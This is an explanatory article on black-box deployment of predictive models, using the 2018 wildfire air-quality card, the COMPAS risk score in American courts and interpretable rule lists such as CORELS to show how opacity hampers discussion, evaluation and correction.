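# Black-Box Deployment of AI Systems: How Opacity Blocks Discussion, Evaluation and Correction

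## What black-box deployment is and what it blocks

Black-box deployment means putting an AI model to use when people outside its developer can see its inputs and outputs but not how one leads to the other. Many machine-learning systems, which derive their rules from data instead of from a programmer's instructions, are deployed this way. For example, a bank, hospital or court enters facts about a person and gets a number back. The person cannot see how the facts led to the number, and often the bank or court cannot either. Critics argue that this stops outsiders from discussing the results, testing them and getting mistakes corrected, and that the models improve more slowly as a result. Defenders answer that complicated models predict better, that companies need their trade secrets, and that people would game any system whose workings they could see.

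### An air-quality reading in the 2018 wildfires

By early August 2018, wildfires had burned more than 749,770 acres in California, and air quality officials had marked large parts of the state red with spots of purple, the colours for unhealthy and very unhealthy air (Michigan Public, 2018). Anyone who searched Google for the local air quality that year could get a card with a number and a rating, powered by the company BreezoMeter.

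The complaint about those ratings comes mainly from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) write that during the fires Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) air quality index with an outside company's proprietary black-box model, which rated pollution levels as safe while people were reporting a layer of ash on their cars. Duke Engineering's podcast episode *Opening the Black Box* (2019) adds that some widgets rated the air in central California as good and ideal for outdoor activities while physicians were urging people to stay indoors. Neither source names the company, but *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions*, an article on the analytics association IAPA's website, names BreezoMeter and says that several other models showed dangerously bad air.

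Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Air Quality & Pollution Widget Smells Off?* (2018) complicates this account. In March 2018, months before the fires, it reported that the card for Beijing had gone from an unhealthy 187 to a healthy 42 within about 20 hours, and asked whether air quality could change that fast. BreezoMeter replied that it could, explaining that low wind had let fine particles build up before the first search and stronger wind had then dispersed them. The company also said that Google's cards showed only the latest data from the government monitoring station nearest to the centre of the city. The cards did not show BreezoMeter's fuller analysis, which adds traffic, local weather and models of how pollution spreads.

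If that was still true during the fires, the cards involved no machine-learning prediction. They showed a government measurement that was out of date or came from the wrong part of town. If Google had changed the feed by then, Rudin and Carlson may be right. BreezoMeter's statement was about Beijing in March, so it doesn't establish which feed Google used during the fires. Rudin and Carlson give no day or town, so readers can't look up what the nearest station measured. The case is therefore weaker evidence of a bad model than people who retell it suggest. It still illustrates opacity, because a person standing next to an ash-covered car could not tell which account was true.

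### Discussion, evaluation and correction

That person might want to argue about the reading, find out how often such readings are wrong, or get this one fixed. Each of these requires different information.

To discuss a model's output, people need to know what it is based on. For the air card, that means which pollutants count, which station the data come from, how old the reading is and which scale turns it into a word like "good". The scale alone can matter, because countries turn raw data into ratings in their own ways, and the US, Canada and Japan each define a separate index, according to Google's help page on air quality. Someone who knows these things can argue, without seeing any source code, about whether a station in the city centre is the right one to show a person in a suburb downwind of a fire, or whether the card should display the last available reading at all while the smoke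 is moving. In the Beijing exchange, readers could only say that the number looked odd until BreezoMeter's remark about the wind gave them something to check against a weather record. People get such answers only if the company is willing and able to give them. When Gizmodo covered a later Google air-quality feature, a company representative could not confirm how Google aggregated its data.

People can evaluate the card without knowing how the model works, but they need its error rates on independent data. An evaluator could log the card's rating every hour for a few hundred places, record what a monitor measured at the same place and hour, and count how often the card showed good air when the monitor showed unhealthy air, and the reverse. The evaluator should count the two errors separately because a false "good" could lead someone with asthma to run in unhealthy air, while a false "unhealthy"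 would only keep them indoors for an afternoon.

It does require knowing something about where the model's data come from. If the card repeats the readings from the nearest government station, an evaluator who checks it against that station will find perfect agreement and learn nothing. This is why external validation means a test by people other than the developer, on data the developer did not use to build the model.

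Ash on a car suggests that the rating was wrong at least once, but it doesn't show how often the rating is wrong. Praise for the product doesn't establish an error rate either. *BreezoMeter Provides Most Accurate Air Quality Information in Face of California Wildfires*, a promotional article by Berzsenyi from the 2020 fire season, presents the company's information as the most accurate in the world. Supporting that ranking would require error rates for BreezoMeter and every competitor. The EPA's Fire and Smoke Map is more open. The agency describes it as a combination of corrected readings from air sensors, regulatory-grade monitors and temporary smoke monitors, which users can compare. This comparison isn't a formal validation, but it lets users see when the sources disagree.

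Correction asks for the most. Somebody has to trace the error to an input, a rule or the training data (the past examples from which the model derived its calculations), and somebody has to be under an obligation to fix it. The California rating could have gone wrong in any of these places:

- The monitor had failed, or its last reading was hours old. That is a bad input.
- The card used the station nearest to the city centre instead of the one nearest to the user. That is a bad rule.
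- A learned model was at work, and its training data held very few days of heavy smoke.

Each of these faults needs a different repair, but from the outside they all produce the same favorable rating. Installing a new monitor won't fix a model that has no examples of smoke to learn from, and retraining the model won't fix a card that reads from the wrong station.

A false alarm around Vancouver shows how an error can be only partly traced when some of the system is closed to inspection. People there received a notice advising them to cut back on strenuous outdoor activity if they had a cough or a sore throat, though pollution was not elevated. A spokesperson for the regional authority, Metro Vancouver, traced the notice to incorrect ozone readings in the province's air quality feed, according to Coast Reporter. The authority's own map did not have the error, and its staff were working with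 other agencies on the problem. Officials could inspect the government data but could not confirm that the company BreezoMeter was using it, so the spokesperson said only that the provincial feed was "likely" its source.

A company can trace an error and still leave it unfixed if no law, contract or regulator requires a fix. A developer who wants to fix a model may also be unable to find the fault. Rudin told Quanta Magazine (2023) that it is really hard to troubleshoot models if you don't know what is in them. This difficulty underlies the claim that black boxes improve more slowly. A user can report a strange output but cannot tell the developer what caused it, which would be more useful.

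### Why outsiders cannot see in

The most common definition of a black box, used by Rudin (2018) in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, covers two different situations. Either the model is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or it is proprietary.

Opacity by complexity affects deep learning models in particular, which pass data through many layers of calculation. Rudin and Carlson mention a study in which such networks, applied to x-ray images, relied on writing that indicated the type of x-ray equipment instead of on the medical content. A network's developers have access to every number inside it, but nobody can read through millions of numbers and notice that a few respond to a label in the corner of the picture.

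In opacity by secrecy, people cannot follow the model because its owner won't show it to them, even if it is short enough to print on an index card.

In her 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, added a third source of opacity, which is outsiders' lack of technical training. The Oxford law professor Ignacio Cofone calls this a literacy gap in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026). Someone trained in statistics or computer science could understand the system, but the people it affects and their lawyers do not have that training. The officials meant to oversee the decision may defer to a vendor whose claims they cannot assess.

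Cofone proposes a remedy for each kind of opacity. Where a model is too complex to explain in full, its engineers can still disclose the data they used, the tests they ran and how often the model gets things wrong. Rudin would go further and replace the model with one that people can understand, at least for high-stakes decisions. Where the people affected by a system lack the technical literacy to understand it, they need an expert to interpret it for them. Where an owner chooses to withhold information, someone needs to examine whether the reason is valid.

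Cofone doubts that owners usually have good reason to keep their systems secret. Some owners fear that people will manipulate their behaviour once they know the criteria. He argues that this is a real danger only if people can change what the criteria measure, the change is easy, and it doesn't actually improve their standing. Those conditions rarely hold together. If a credit model relies on years of payment history, people have to pay their bills on time for years to game it, which makes them better credit risks. He has more sympathy for trade secrets in competitive markets for consumer products, which is arguably where an air-quality card belongs. He has much less where public money pays for the system, or where it feeds into regulated decisions about credit, employment or insurance. Trade secrecy doesn't justify refusing a request for error rates, because a company can publish those without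 revealing any code.

A remedy for one kind of opacity can be useless against another. If a court forces a company to publish a deep network, the public gets an enormous file of numbers that doesn't explain the network's outputs. Teaching judges statistics achieves little if the vendor keeps its formula secret. When an owner withholds a model, outsiders also have no good way to check the claim that it is too complex to explain. One more line of text on the air card would have been enough to explain its reading if the card repeated the nearest station's last reading, but not if it used a learned model.

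A system's opacity depends on who is trying to inspect it. The same model can be fully open to its developer, partly open to the hospital that buys it, and closed to the patient. Cofone therefore wants graded disclosure, in which independent auditors review code under confidentiality agreements, regulators receive detailed validation studies, and the public gets aggregated performance reports. People disagree about how much access auditors need, which could range from only querying the model to examining its internals and the documents about its development.

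### A refused loan

An example helps to distinguish several more terms. An imaginary bank scores loan applicants by a short rule. Everyone starts with 10 points. The bank subtracts 4 for a missed payment in the past year, 3 if debt payments exceed 40% of income, and 2 for less than a year in the current job. It lends to anyone who scores at least 6. An applicant with a steady job, one recent missed payment and debt payments above 40% of her income scores 3, so the bank refuses her.

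This rule is an interpretable model, one limited in form so that a person can follow its actual computation. Rudin cautions that no definition can suit every purpose, because what makes a model readable depends on the field. For structured data such as a bank's records, having few factors is often a useful measure of readability, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

Suppose the bank now replaces the rule with a black box. To explain its decisions to applicants, it trains a second model to imitate the black box. The second model provides a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards. In Rudin's lending example, the explanation is that the black box rates applicants who are behind on existing credit as more likely to default. But the second model only has to match the black box's outputs, and may use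 different variables to do so. For example, the black box might mark people down for short employment, while the second model attributes those refusals to missed payments because the two tend to occur together in the bank's records. The applicant would then get a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. Rudin also points out that when something goes wrong, there are now two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

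Suppose the bank used the short rule and refused the applicant because of a missed payment that belongs to another customer with the same name. Without the false entry, her score is 7 and the bank lends. Contestability is her ability to challenge the decision as wrong, have an employee review the record and get the refusal overturned.

Recourse, by contrast, takes the present decision as correct and concerns what she can change about her own situation to get a different one. If the missed payment was hers, she can pay down her debts until they take less than 40% of her income, which would bring her score to 6 points and get her a loan. The bank could tell her this in a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change in the input would have changed the decision, such as "With lower debt payments, you would have been approved."

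That statement is just as true when the missed payment is somebody else's. An applicant who is told nothing more might spend a year paying off debts to get a loan she already qualified for. To contest the refusal, she needs to know what the bank recorded about her, which a list of ways to improve her next application won't include. If the model is a black box, she also depends on the bank to rerun it with the corrected record, because nobody else can work out whether the correction changes the result.

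### How the criticism spread

Research on models that people can read goes back at least to the early 1990s, by Rudin's account. The wider public argument took its name from *The Black Box Society* (2015), the law professor Frank Pasquale's book on credit and reputation scores, search engines and finance. Pasquale mainly criticised companies for using trade secrecy to hide their methods while they learned more and more about people. Models were also becoming harder to understand, even when nothing was secret. On the Duke podcast, Rudin dates that shift to 2012, when deep learning did strikingly well on an image-recognition benchmark and people then began to apply black-box methods to high-stakes decisions. Over the following decade, critics made the same complaint about opacity in hospital software, health insurers and welfare agencies. American courts were among the first public institutions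 to face it, after the news organisation ProPublica alleged in 2016 that COMPAS, a proprietary score used by judges and parole boards, was racially biased.

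## COMPAS, a secret risk score in American courts

COMPAS is a set of risk scores that American courts, jails and parole boards use to estimate how likely someone is to commit another crime. The name stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, the company that developed and sells it, now does business as equivant.

### What the company sells and what it withholds

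To produce a score, an official goes through a person's criminal file, interviews them and fills in a long questionnaire. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes the resulting report. Three bars, each running from 1 to 10, show the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. A separate part covers needs such as housing, work and treatment for drug use.

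Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. Other officials then began using it for more serious decisions. Broward County in Florida uses it mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016). In Wisconsin, officials attach its results to the report that a judge reads before sentencing. Parole boards consult it when deciding whether to release a prisoner.

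The company publishes a guide for practitioners that names the ingredients of the scores. For the violence score it gives this formula:

violence score = (age × −w) + (age at first arrest × −w) + (history of violence × w) + (vocation and education × w) + (history of noncompliance × w)

Each w is a weight, the weights may all differ, and Northpointe keeps them all secret. Three of the five inputs are subscales, which combine the answers to several questions. The guide lists the questions in each subscale but doesn't explain how the answers are combined. The software then converts the raw result to a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the results of a local population.

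COMPAS reportedly isn't machine learning, although people often cite it as an example of machine learning gone wrong. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, call it the product of years of sociological study. They report that the company has since described it as logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted factors and converts the sum into a probability. If that is right, the formula would fit on a page and a defence lawyer could work through it with a calculator. COMPAS would then be opaque only because the company keeps the formula secret. That secrecy also prevents outsiders from confirming the company's description.

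### A parole denial that Glenn Rodríguez could not undo

A parole board refused to release a prisoner named Glenn Rodríguez because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. Someone had entered a wrong answer on his form, and he noticed it only after the board had turned him down. Rudin and colleagues, who take the case from two 2017 articles by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, explain that he could not show the error had affected his score because he did not know how much weight, if any, the answer carried. If he had known the weights, he could have recalculated the score with the right answer and shown the board the difference.

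In a 2020 reply to Rudin and her co-authors, Northpointe representatives Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza wrote that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. An agency could therefore have recalculated Rodríguez's score. But he had no access himself, so he depended on officials to rerun a calculation that might prove their own colleagues wrong.

It isn't known how often a wrong entry changes a score, but a rough estimate of how often a form contains one is possible. Suppose officials get each of the survey's roughly 130 items wrong 1% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that every item is right is then 0.99^130, or about 27%, which leaves a 73% chance of at least one error. The average form would have 1.3 errors, and about 37% of forms would have two or more. Rudin and colleagues' claim that a 1% error rate could put multiple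 wrong entries on almost every form is therefore too strong.

The company objects that most of the survey has nothing to do with risk. Jackson and Mendoza criticised Rudin and her co-authors for saying that COMPAS relies on 137 variables, since most of these are used for the needs assessment. A rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), accepts that the violence score depends on at most 26 of the 137. With 26 items, the chance of at least one error falls from 73% to 23%.

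In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a critical study from January 2018, equivant puts the number of inputs to the risk assessment much lower, at six. With six inputs, the chance of an error would be 6%. However, the company may be counting each subscale as a single input. The published violence formula has only five components, but officials have to enter up to 26 answers to calculate it, and any of them could be wrong. The 23% figure is therefore the better estimate if the 1% error rate is about right. Many of those errors would not change the final score, but the person scored cannot tell which ones.

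Errors can also make people look safer than they are. In the Broward County records, Rudin and colleagues found a man with a violence score of 1 despite 22 arrests and 40 charges, including attempted robbery with a deadly weapon. Only the two age terms in the company's formula can lower a score, and the researchers argue that a score like his should be impossible unless someone entered his record wrongly or left it out.

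Another possible explanation is that the researchers were looking at the wrong man's record. Much of their data came from ProPublica, whose reporters had matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. When the reporters checked a random sample of 400 matches, 3.75% were wrong. At that rate, there would be hundreds of mismatches among more than 10,000 defendants, and a search for the strangest cases would tend to pick out those mismatches. If the formula were published, researchers could recalculate each score from the record and see which results differ from the reported ones.

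Publishing a formula doesn't stop people from entering the wrong data. In California, which used a very simple scoring system, an official recorded far too short a criminal history for a defendant. The court released him, and he murdered a bystander before his trial.

### What Eric Loomis asked the court for

The best-known legal challenge to COMPAS began with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high on all three risk scores. The report also included a warning from the state's Department of Corrections that risk scores are not intended to determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison.

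The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the scores were a factor in choosing the sentence. When the judge ruled out probation, he mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that courts should never consider a COMPAS risk score at sentencing. His lawyer Rosenberg (2016) argued in the brief for Loomis that COMPAS's secrecy prevented defendants from challenging its scientific validity, and that it was unconstitutional for the score to take gender into account. Loomis also claimed that a score derived from group data denied him an individual sentence. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

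In July 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Loomis. The justices reasoned that he had seen the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions with their answers, such as the number of times police had arrested him before (12), and he could check each answer. He could also argue that other information showed the scores were wrong.

This reasoning doesn't deal with mistakes in the calculation, and it only partly deals with mistakes in the inputs. Rodríguez had found his wrong entry, but finding it didn't help him because he could not connect it to the score.

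The two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used gender. Loomis contended that it counted gender as a risk factor. The state replied that COMPAS used the same calculation for both sexes and then ranked each person against others of the same gender. Adding points for being male would raise a male defendant's score, while ranking him against other men, who reoffend more often than women on average, would probably give him a lower score than ranking him against everybody. Nobody in the courtroom could say which account was true. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate and was therefore acceptable, without establishing how COMPAS used it.

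### What the court allowed

Under the ruling, judges may use COMPAS to identify low-risk offenders who could be kept out of prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the terms of probation. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It must not be the deciding factor on supervision, and the judge has to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. These rules are hard to apply together, because a judge who diverts offenders with low scores from prison, and doesn't divert others because their scores are high, has used COMPAS to decide who goes to prison.

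The court also ordered that any presentence report with a COMPAS score in it must carry written warnings:

- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
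- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools also need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

These warnings give a judge reasons to distrust the score but no way to work out how much to discount it. Chief Justice Roggensack insisted in a separate opinion that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, which doesn't solve that problem. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and had got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused the offer over her dissent.

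The law professor Brandon Garrett later pointed out the irony that the court had relied on judges' freedom to discount the score, although judges understand the calculation no better than the defence does. Rudin and colleagues illustrate his point with a judge who wants to give a defendant credit for joining a new drug treatment programme. The judge can't sensibly weigh the programme against the defendant's age and record without knowing how many points they added to the score.

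The same problem arises with the current charge, which COMPAS leaves out of the score. One man in the Broward data was facing a kidnapping charge but had no earlier offences, and he received the lowest score, 1. A judge who doesn't know about the omission could assume that the score takes the kidnapping charge into account.

### ProPublica's count of the errors

Outsiders were able to measure how often COMPAS is wrong despite its secrecy. ProPublica used Florida's strong open-records laws to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had scored in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters kept only the pretrial cases, looked up each person's later criminal record and counted new arrests within two years. In the main comparison, which covered 7,214 people, they treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

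| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, but scored medium or high | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rearrested, but scored low | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Rearrested, among those scored medium or high | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica based its charge of racial bias on the top two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score. Among those who reoffended, white defendants were more likely than black ones to have received a low score.

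Using the kind of comparison in the bottom row, equivant's *Response to ProPublica* maintains that the scores are equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Roughly six in ten people in each group who received a medium or high score were rearrested, so such a score did mean about the same thing for both. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias.

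Both sides' numbers can be right because the groups had different rearrest rates. In ProPublica's data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were rearrested. At those rates, even if a score flagged the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its warnings were correct equally often in both, its false alarm rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. ProPublica measured a ratio of 1.9, so most of the gap would remain even if the score met the company's standard of fairness perfectly.

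The data also had a flaw. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had mishandled the cutoff date for their two-year follow-up, which left too many reoffenders in the sample. Correcting this lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction also changes the percentages in the bottom row of the table, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates that ProPublica based its case on.

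Barenstein could find this mistake because ProPublica had published its data and code. The public evaluation of COMPAS, including its errors, went ahead without access to the formula. Publishing the formula would not have ended the argument over which row of the table matters most, because that argument is about what fairness requires.

### Why a regression could not settle the question of race

ProPublica made another claim, which did depend on how COMPAS calculates its scores. Its reporters used a logistic regression to predict whether a defendant got a medium or high score from race, age, sex, the number of earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person went on to reoffend. With the other factors held constant, Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. This seems to mean that COMPAS gives people higher scores for being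 Black, or for something closely tied to it.

ProPublica's regression shows that race affected COMPAS scores only if it accounted properly for everything else, and its treatment of age was a problem. ProPublica sorted defendants into three age groups (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) and treated everyone within a group as the same age. But COMPAS scores fall steadily as people get older, so a 26-year-old will tend to score higher than a 44-year-old with the same record. Black defendants in the Broward data were younger, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants. If they were also younger within each age group, they would tend to score above the group's average because of their age, and the regression would count the difference as an effect of race.

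The regression also lacked many of the score's inputs. The general score draws on 12 questions about work and education and 10 about drug use, and ProPublica had none of the answers. One survey question is about how hard it is for the person to find a job above minimum wage. If Black defendants report difficulty more often, and such answers raise the score, the regression will show an association between race and the score even though COMPAS never uses race directly.

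Rudin and colleagues tried to do better by working backwards from the company's own description. In the published formula, everything except the age terms can only raise a score, so a person with no criminal history before the current arrest and the least risky answers to all other questions should have the lowest possible score for their age. If the data include such a person at most ages, the lower edge of a plot of raw scores against age shows how much age alone contributes.

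That edge was bent, although according to the guide's formula it should be a straight line. The general score fell by about 0.056 points per year of age up to 33, by 0.033 from there to about 50, and by 0.021 after that. On this estimate, a 26-year-old scores almost 0.8 raw points higher than a 44-year-old because of age alone, a difference that ProPublica's regression did not account for. The violence score fell even more unevenly, by about 0.2 points a year until the age of 22 and much more slowly afterwards.

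They then subtracted the age effect and tested whether race helped predict what was left. Adding race reduced the typical error of their best model only slightly, from 0.521 to 0.506 for the general score and from 0.452 to 0.443 for the violence score. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account, and that ProPublica's claim was wrong.

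This is good evidence against ProPublica's regression, but much weaker evidence that COMPAS is free of racial proxies. Criminal history also explained surprisingly little of the remainder, so something else must account for it. That could be noise in the records or the questions on work and drug use, which Rudin and her co-authors, like ProPublica, could not see. They raise this possibility and acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses.

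Jackson and Mendoza's reply came close to confirming the part about age. As Rudin and colleagues quote them, they called the formula in the guide "clearly informal" and said that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. So COMPAS may well apply a nonlinear transformation to age before adding it to the score, and the company had not told the guide's readers. Rudin and her co-authors respond that the guide prints an equation, which a practitioner or reporter could easily take at face value.

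If the COMPAS formula had been published, anyone could have read whether race was an input, how age affected the score and how much weight the question about finding a job carried. Instead, two research teams spent years making inferences from incomplete data and came to opposite conclusions. Publication alone would not have shown whether the weights were fair. To illustrate this, Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger and for nobody else. The rule is fully transparent and doesn't use race, yet its false alarm rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. People can still debate the rule knowing exactly what it does.

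### The trade-secret defence

The argument for letting Northpointe keep its formula secret is the usual one for intellectual property, that a company that has to give away its research can't easily earn back what it spent. Rudin and colleagues accept that it seems reasonable to protect a company that spent years on such a model. But they argue that the courts didn't need the company to build one, because academics have been willing to build risk models for free and those models predict just as well.

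There is a fair amount of evidence that simpler methods are as accurate as COMPAS. Justice Abrahamson's opinion cites a 2014 study by Zhang and colleagues in which a model using four facts about a person (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) did as well as COMPAS. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) reports the same result for people with little or no expertise in criminal justice and for a simple linear formula. Rudin's own group makes the same claim for a model of three short rules.

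The company's statement about six inputs was a response to the 2018 study. In it, equivant objected that the researchers had probably built and tested their simple formula on the same data, which makes a model look better than it is. It also argued that equal accuracy counted in COMPAS's favour, since it added to the evidence that the tool meets the accepted standard. That standard is an AUC of 0.70, which means that if you pick at random one person who reoffends and one who doesn't, the reoffender has the higher score 70% of the time. (ProPublica's closest measure in Broward was between 64% and 66%.) Even if the company is right, this doesn't help the trade-secret defence, because if a formula that anyone can read performs as well as the secret one, the public gets no extra accuracy from the secrecy.

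A better argument for the company is that COMPAS does more than predict crime. Jackson and Mendoza describe a suite of scores, each with its own purpose and basis in criminological theory, and the statistician Greg Ridgeway likewise complained that Rudin and her co-authors had neglected the needs assessment. A probation officer can't use a four-fact model to find out who needs drug treatment. Rudin and her co-authors ask in reply whether the officer needs all of the 130-odd questions, some of which are about family members' arrests and addictions. The question is reasonable, but they don't test the needs assessment, and their evidence about accuracy applies only to risk.

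Sarah Desmarais, a psychologist who studies risk assessment, thought COMPAS was getting too much attention, since less flawed tools already exist. In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2020), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova agrees that transparency is important but argues that a simple public formula isn't enough. Judges use scores to inform their decisions, and no equation describes how they get from a score to a decision, so a defendant could know every weight in COMPAS and still not know how the judge used the score.

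Chouldechova also wrote that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to detect in a simple model than in a black box. Rudin and colleagues reply that ProPublica would hardly have written its article if everyone had known that COMPAS was a simple function of age and criminal history. That may be true, but it doesn't address her point. If police arrest people more readily in some neighbourhoods than in others, a formula that counts arrests will reproduce that difference in its scores, and reading the formula won't reveal it.

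The two sides had moved closer on secrecy by the end of the exchange. According to the rejoinder, Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent. An inventor who gets a patent has to disclose the invention and in return can stop others from selling it. That would protect the company from competitors while letting a prisoner check his own score, which suggests that Northpointe could disclose the model without giving the product away.

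### COMPAS in 2026

Ten years after Loomis, officials still use COMPAS and researchers are still testing it. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) examines its accuracy in predicting misconduct by inmates over four years at a jail in New Mexico. Jails can use such predictions to assign housing, programmes and security staff. According to the study, Jackson and Mendoza carried out the jail's previous validation in 2020. If they are the same two people who answered Rudin on the company's behalf that year, the jail had been relying on the developer's own test rather than an external one.

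The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, so the decision on secret scores binds only Wisconsin courts. The Wisconsin justices expected their list of warnings to change with new research and said that officials should update it regularly. For example, a Wisconsin validation study would remove or replace the warning that none exists. But the ruling sets no deadline for such a study and doesn't require Northpointe to disclose the weights.

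## Replacing black boxes with models people can read

Publishing a short formula like the one behind COMPAS would let defendants check their own scores, but publishing a deep network would not. The usual remedy is to keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should instead use an interpretable model from the start. She thinks post-hoc explanations can't do what people want them to do, and that interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes, or nearly as accurate.

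### What is wrong with explaining a black box afterwards

Rudin's first objection to explanations of black boxes is that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model's calculation exactly, people could use it to make the predictions and would not need the black box.

Suppose a bank's explanation model agrees with its black box about 90% of loan applicants. For the other 10%, one model approves the loan and the other refuses it, so the bank has no valid reason to give these applicants. The bank can find them by comparing the two outputs, but this won't reveal the applicants whom both models refuse for different reasons.

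Image recognition is often explained with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the result. Rudin shows that, for a photograph of a Siberian husky, the map meant to explain the label "husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Both highlight the dog, and neither gives any idea why the network would connect those pixels with a dog or a flute. Rudin complains that researchers who demonstrate such methods tend to show only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

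When developers use a second model to explain a black box, they can't tell whether an absurd explanation means the black box relied on something absurd or the second model described it incorrectly. Rudin would like people to call the results of these methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of "explanations."

Her argument applies to a simplified copy of a whole model, not to every true statement about a black box. A bank can rerun its model with one of an applicant's numbers changed and correctly report that the result would have been different. Such a counterfactual explanation can be exactly right about that applicant even if nobody understands the model.

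### Trading accuracy against length

An interpretable model has to be short enough to read and accurate enough to use. Rudin combines the two requirements in one quantity, which the computer tries to make as small as possible:

(fraction of training cases that the model misclassifies) + λ × (size of the model)

The size can be, for example, the number of rules in a list. The developer chooses the number λ (lambda), which sets the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, each rule adds 0.01 to the total, so a rule is only worth including if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. With 10,000 training cases, the rule would have to correct at least 100 more mistakes than it causes.

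For example, a list of three rules that misclassifies 34% of cases has a total of 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A list of five rules that misclassifies 33% has a total of 0.33 + 0.05 = 0.38. The computer picks the three rules, although they make slightly more mistakes. If λ were zero, extra rules would add nothing to the total, and the computer could keep adding rules that fit only a handful of people.

Finding the list with the smallest total is hard because there are so many lists. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) started with about 122 possible conditions, such as being male and aged 18 to 20. These can form about 1.8 million lists of three and 25 billion lists of five. Older methods avoid the problem by picking the most useful condition, then the next most useful, and never revisiting those choices. According to Rudin,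 they might end up with 200 conditions where five would have been just as accurate.

Angelino and colleagues, including Rudin, developed CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), a method that discards lists in bulk. Suppose the best list so far has a total of 0.37, and the program is considering lists that begin with a certain pair of rules. If those two rules alone misclassify 36% of all the people in the data, any list that begins with them has a total of at least 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38. Later rules can't correct these mistakes, because each person gets the prediction of the first rule that fits. The program can therefore drop all these lists without examining them.

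When CORELS finishes, it has examined or ruled out every list made from those conditions, which proves that none has a smaller total on the training data than the one it returns. A different kind of readable model might still do better, and the best list for past cases may not be the best for new ones.

### Three rules for Broward County

Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS on the Broward County records that ProPublica had published, and one of the results was this list:

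1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

If none of the rules fits, the list predicts no arrest. (Some versions put the age band in the second rule at 21 to 22.)

A 22-year-old man with one prior offence fits none of the rules, so the model predicts no arrest. If a clerk enters his offence twice, his record shows two priors, the second rule fits, and the prediction changes to an arrest. His lawyer can see that the rule applied because he is between 21 and 23 and his record shows two or three priors. The man knows he has only one, so the lawyer can go through the list again with the right number and show the judge in a few seconds that the prediction was wrong. Glenn Rodríguez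 could not do this when he found the wrong entry on his COMPAS form.

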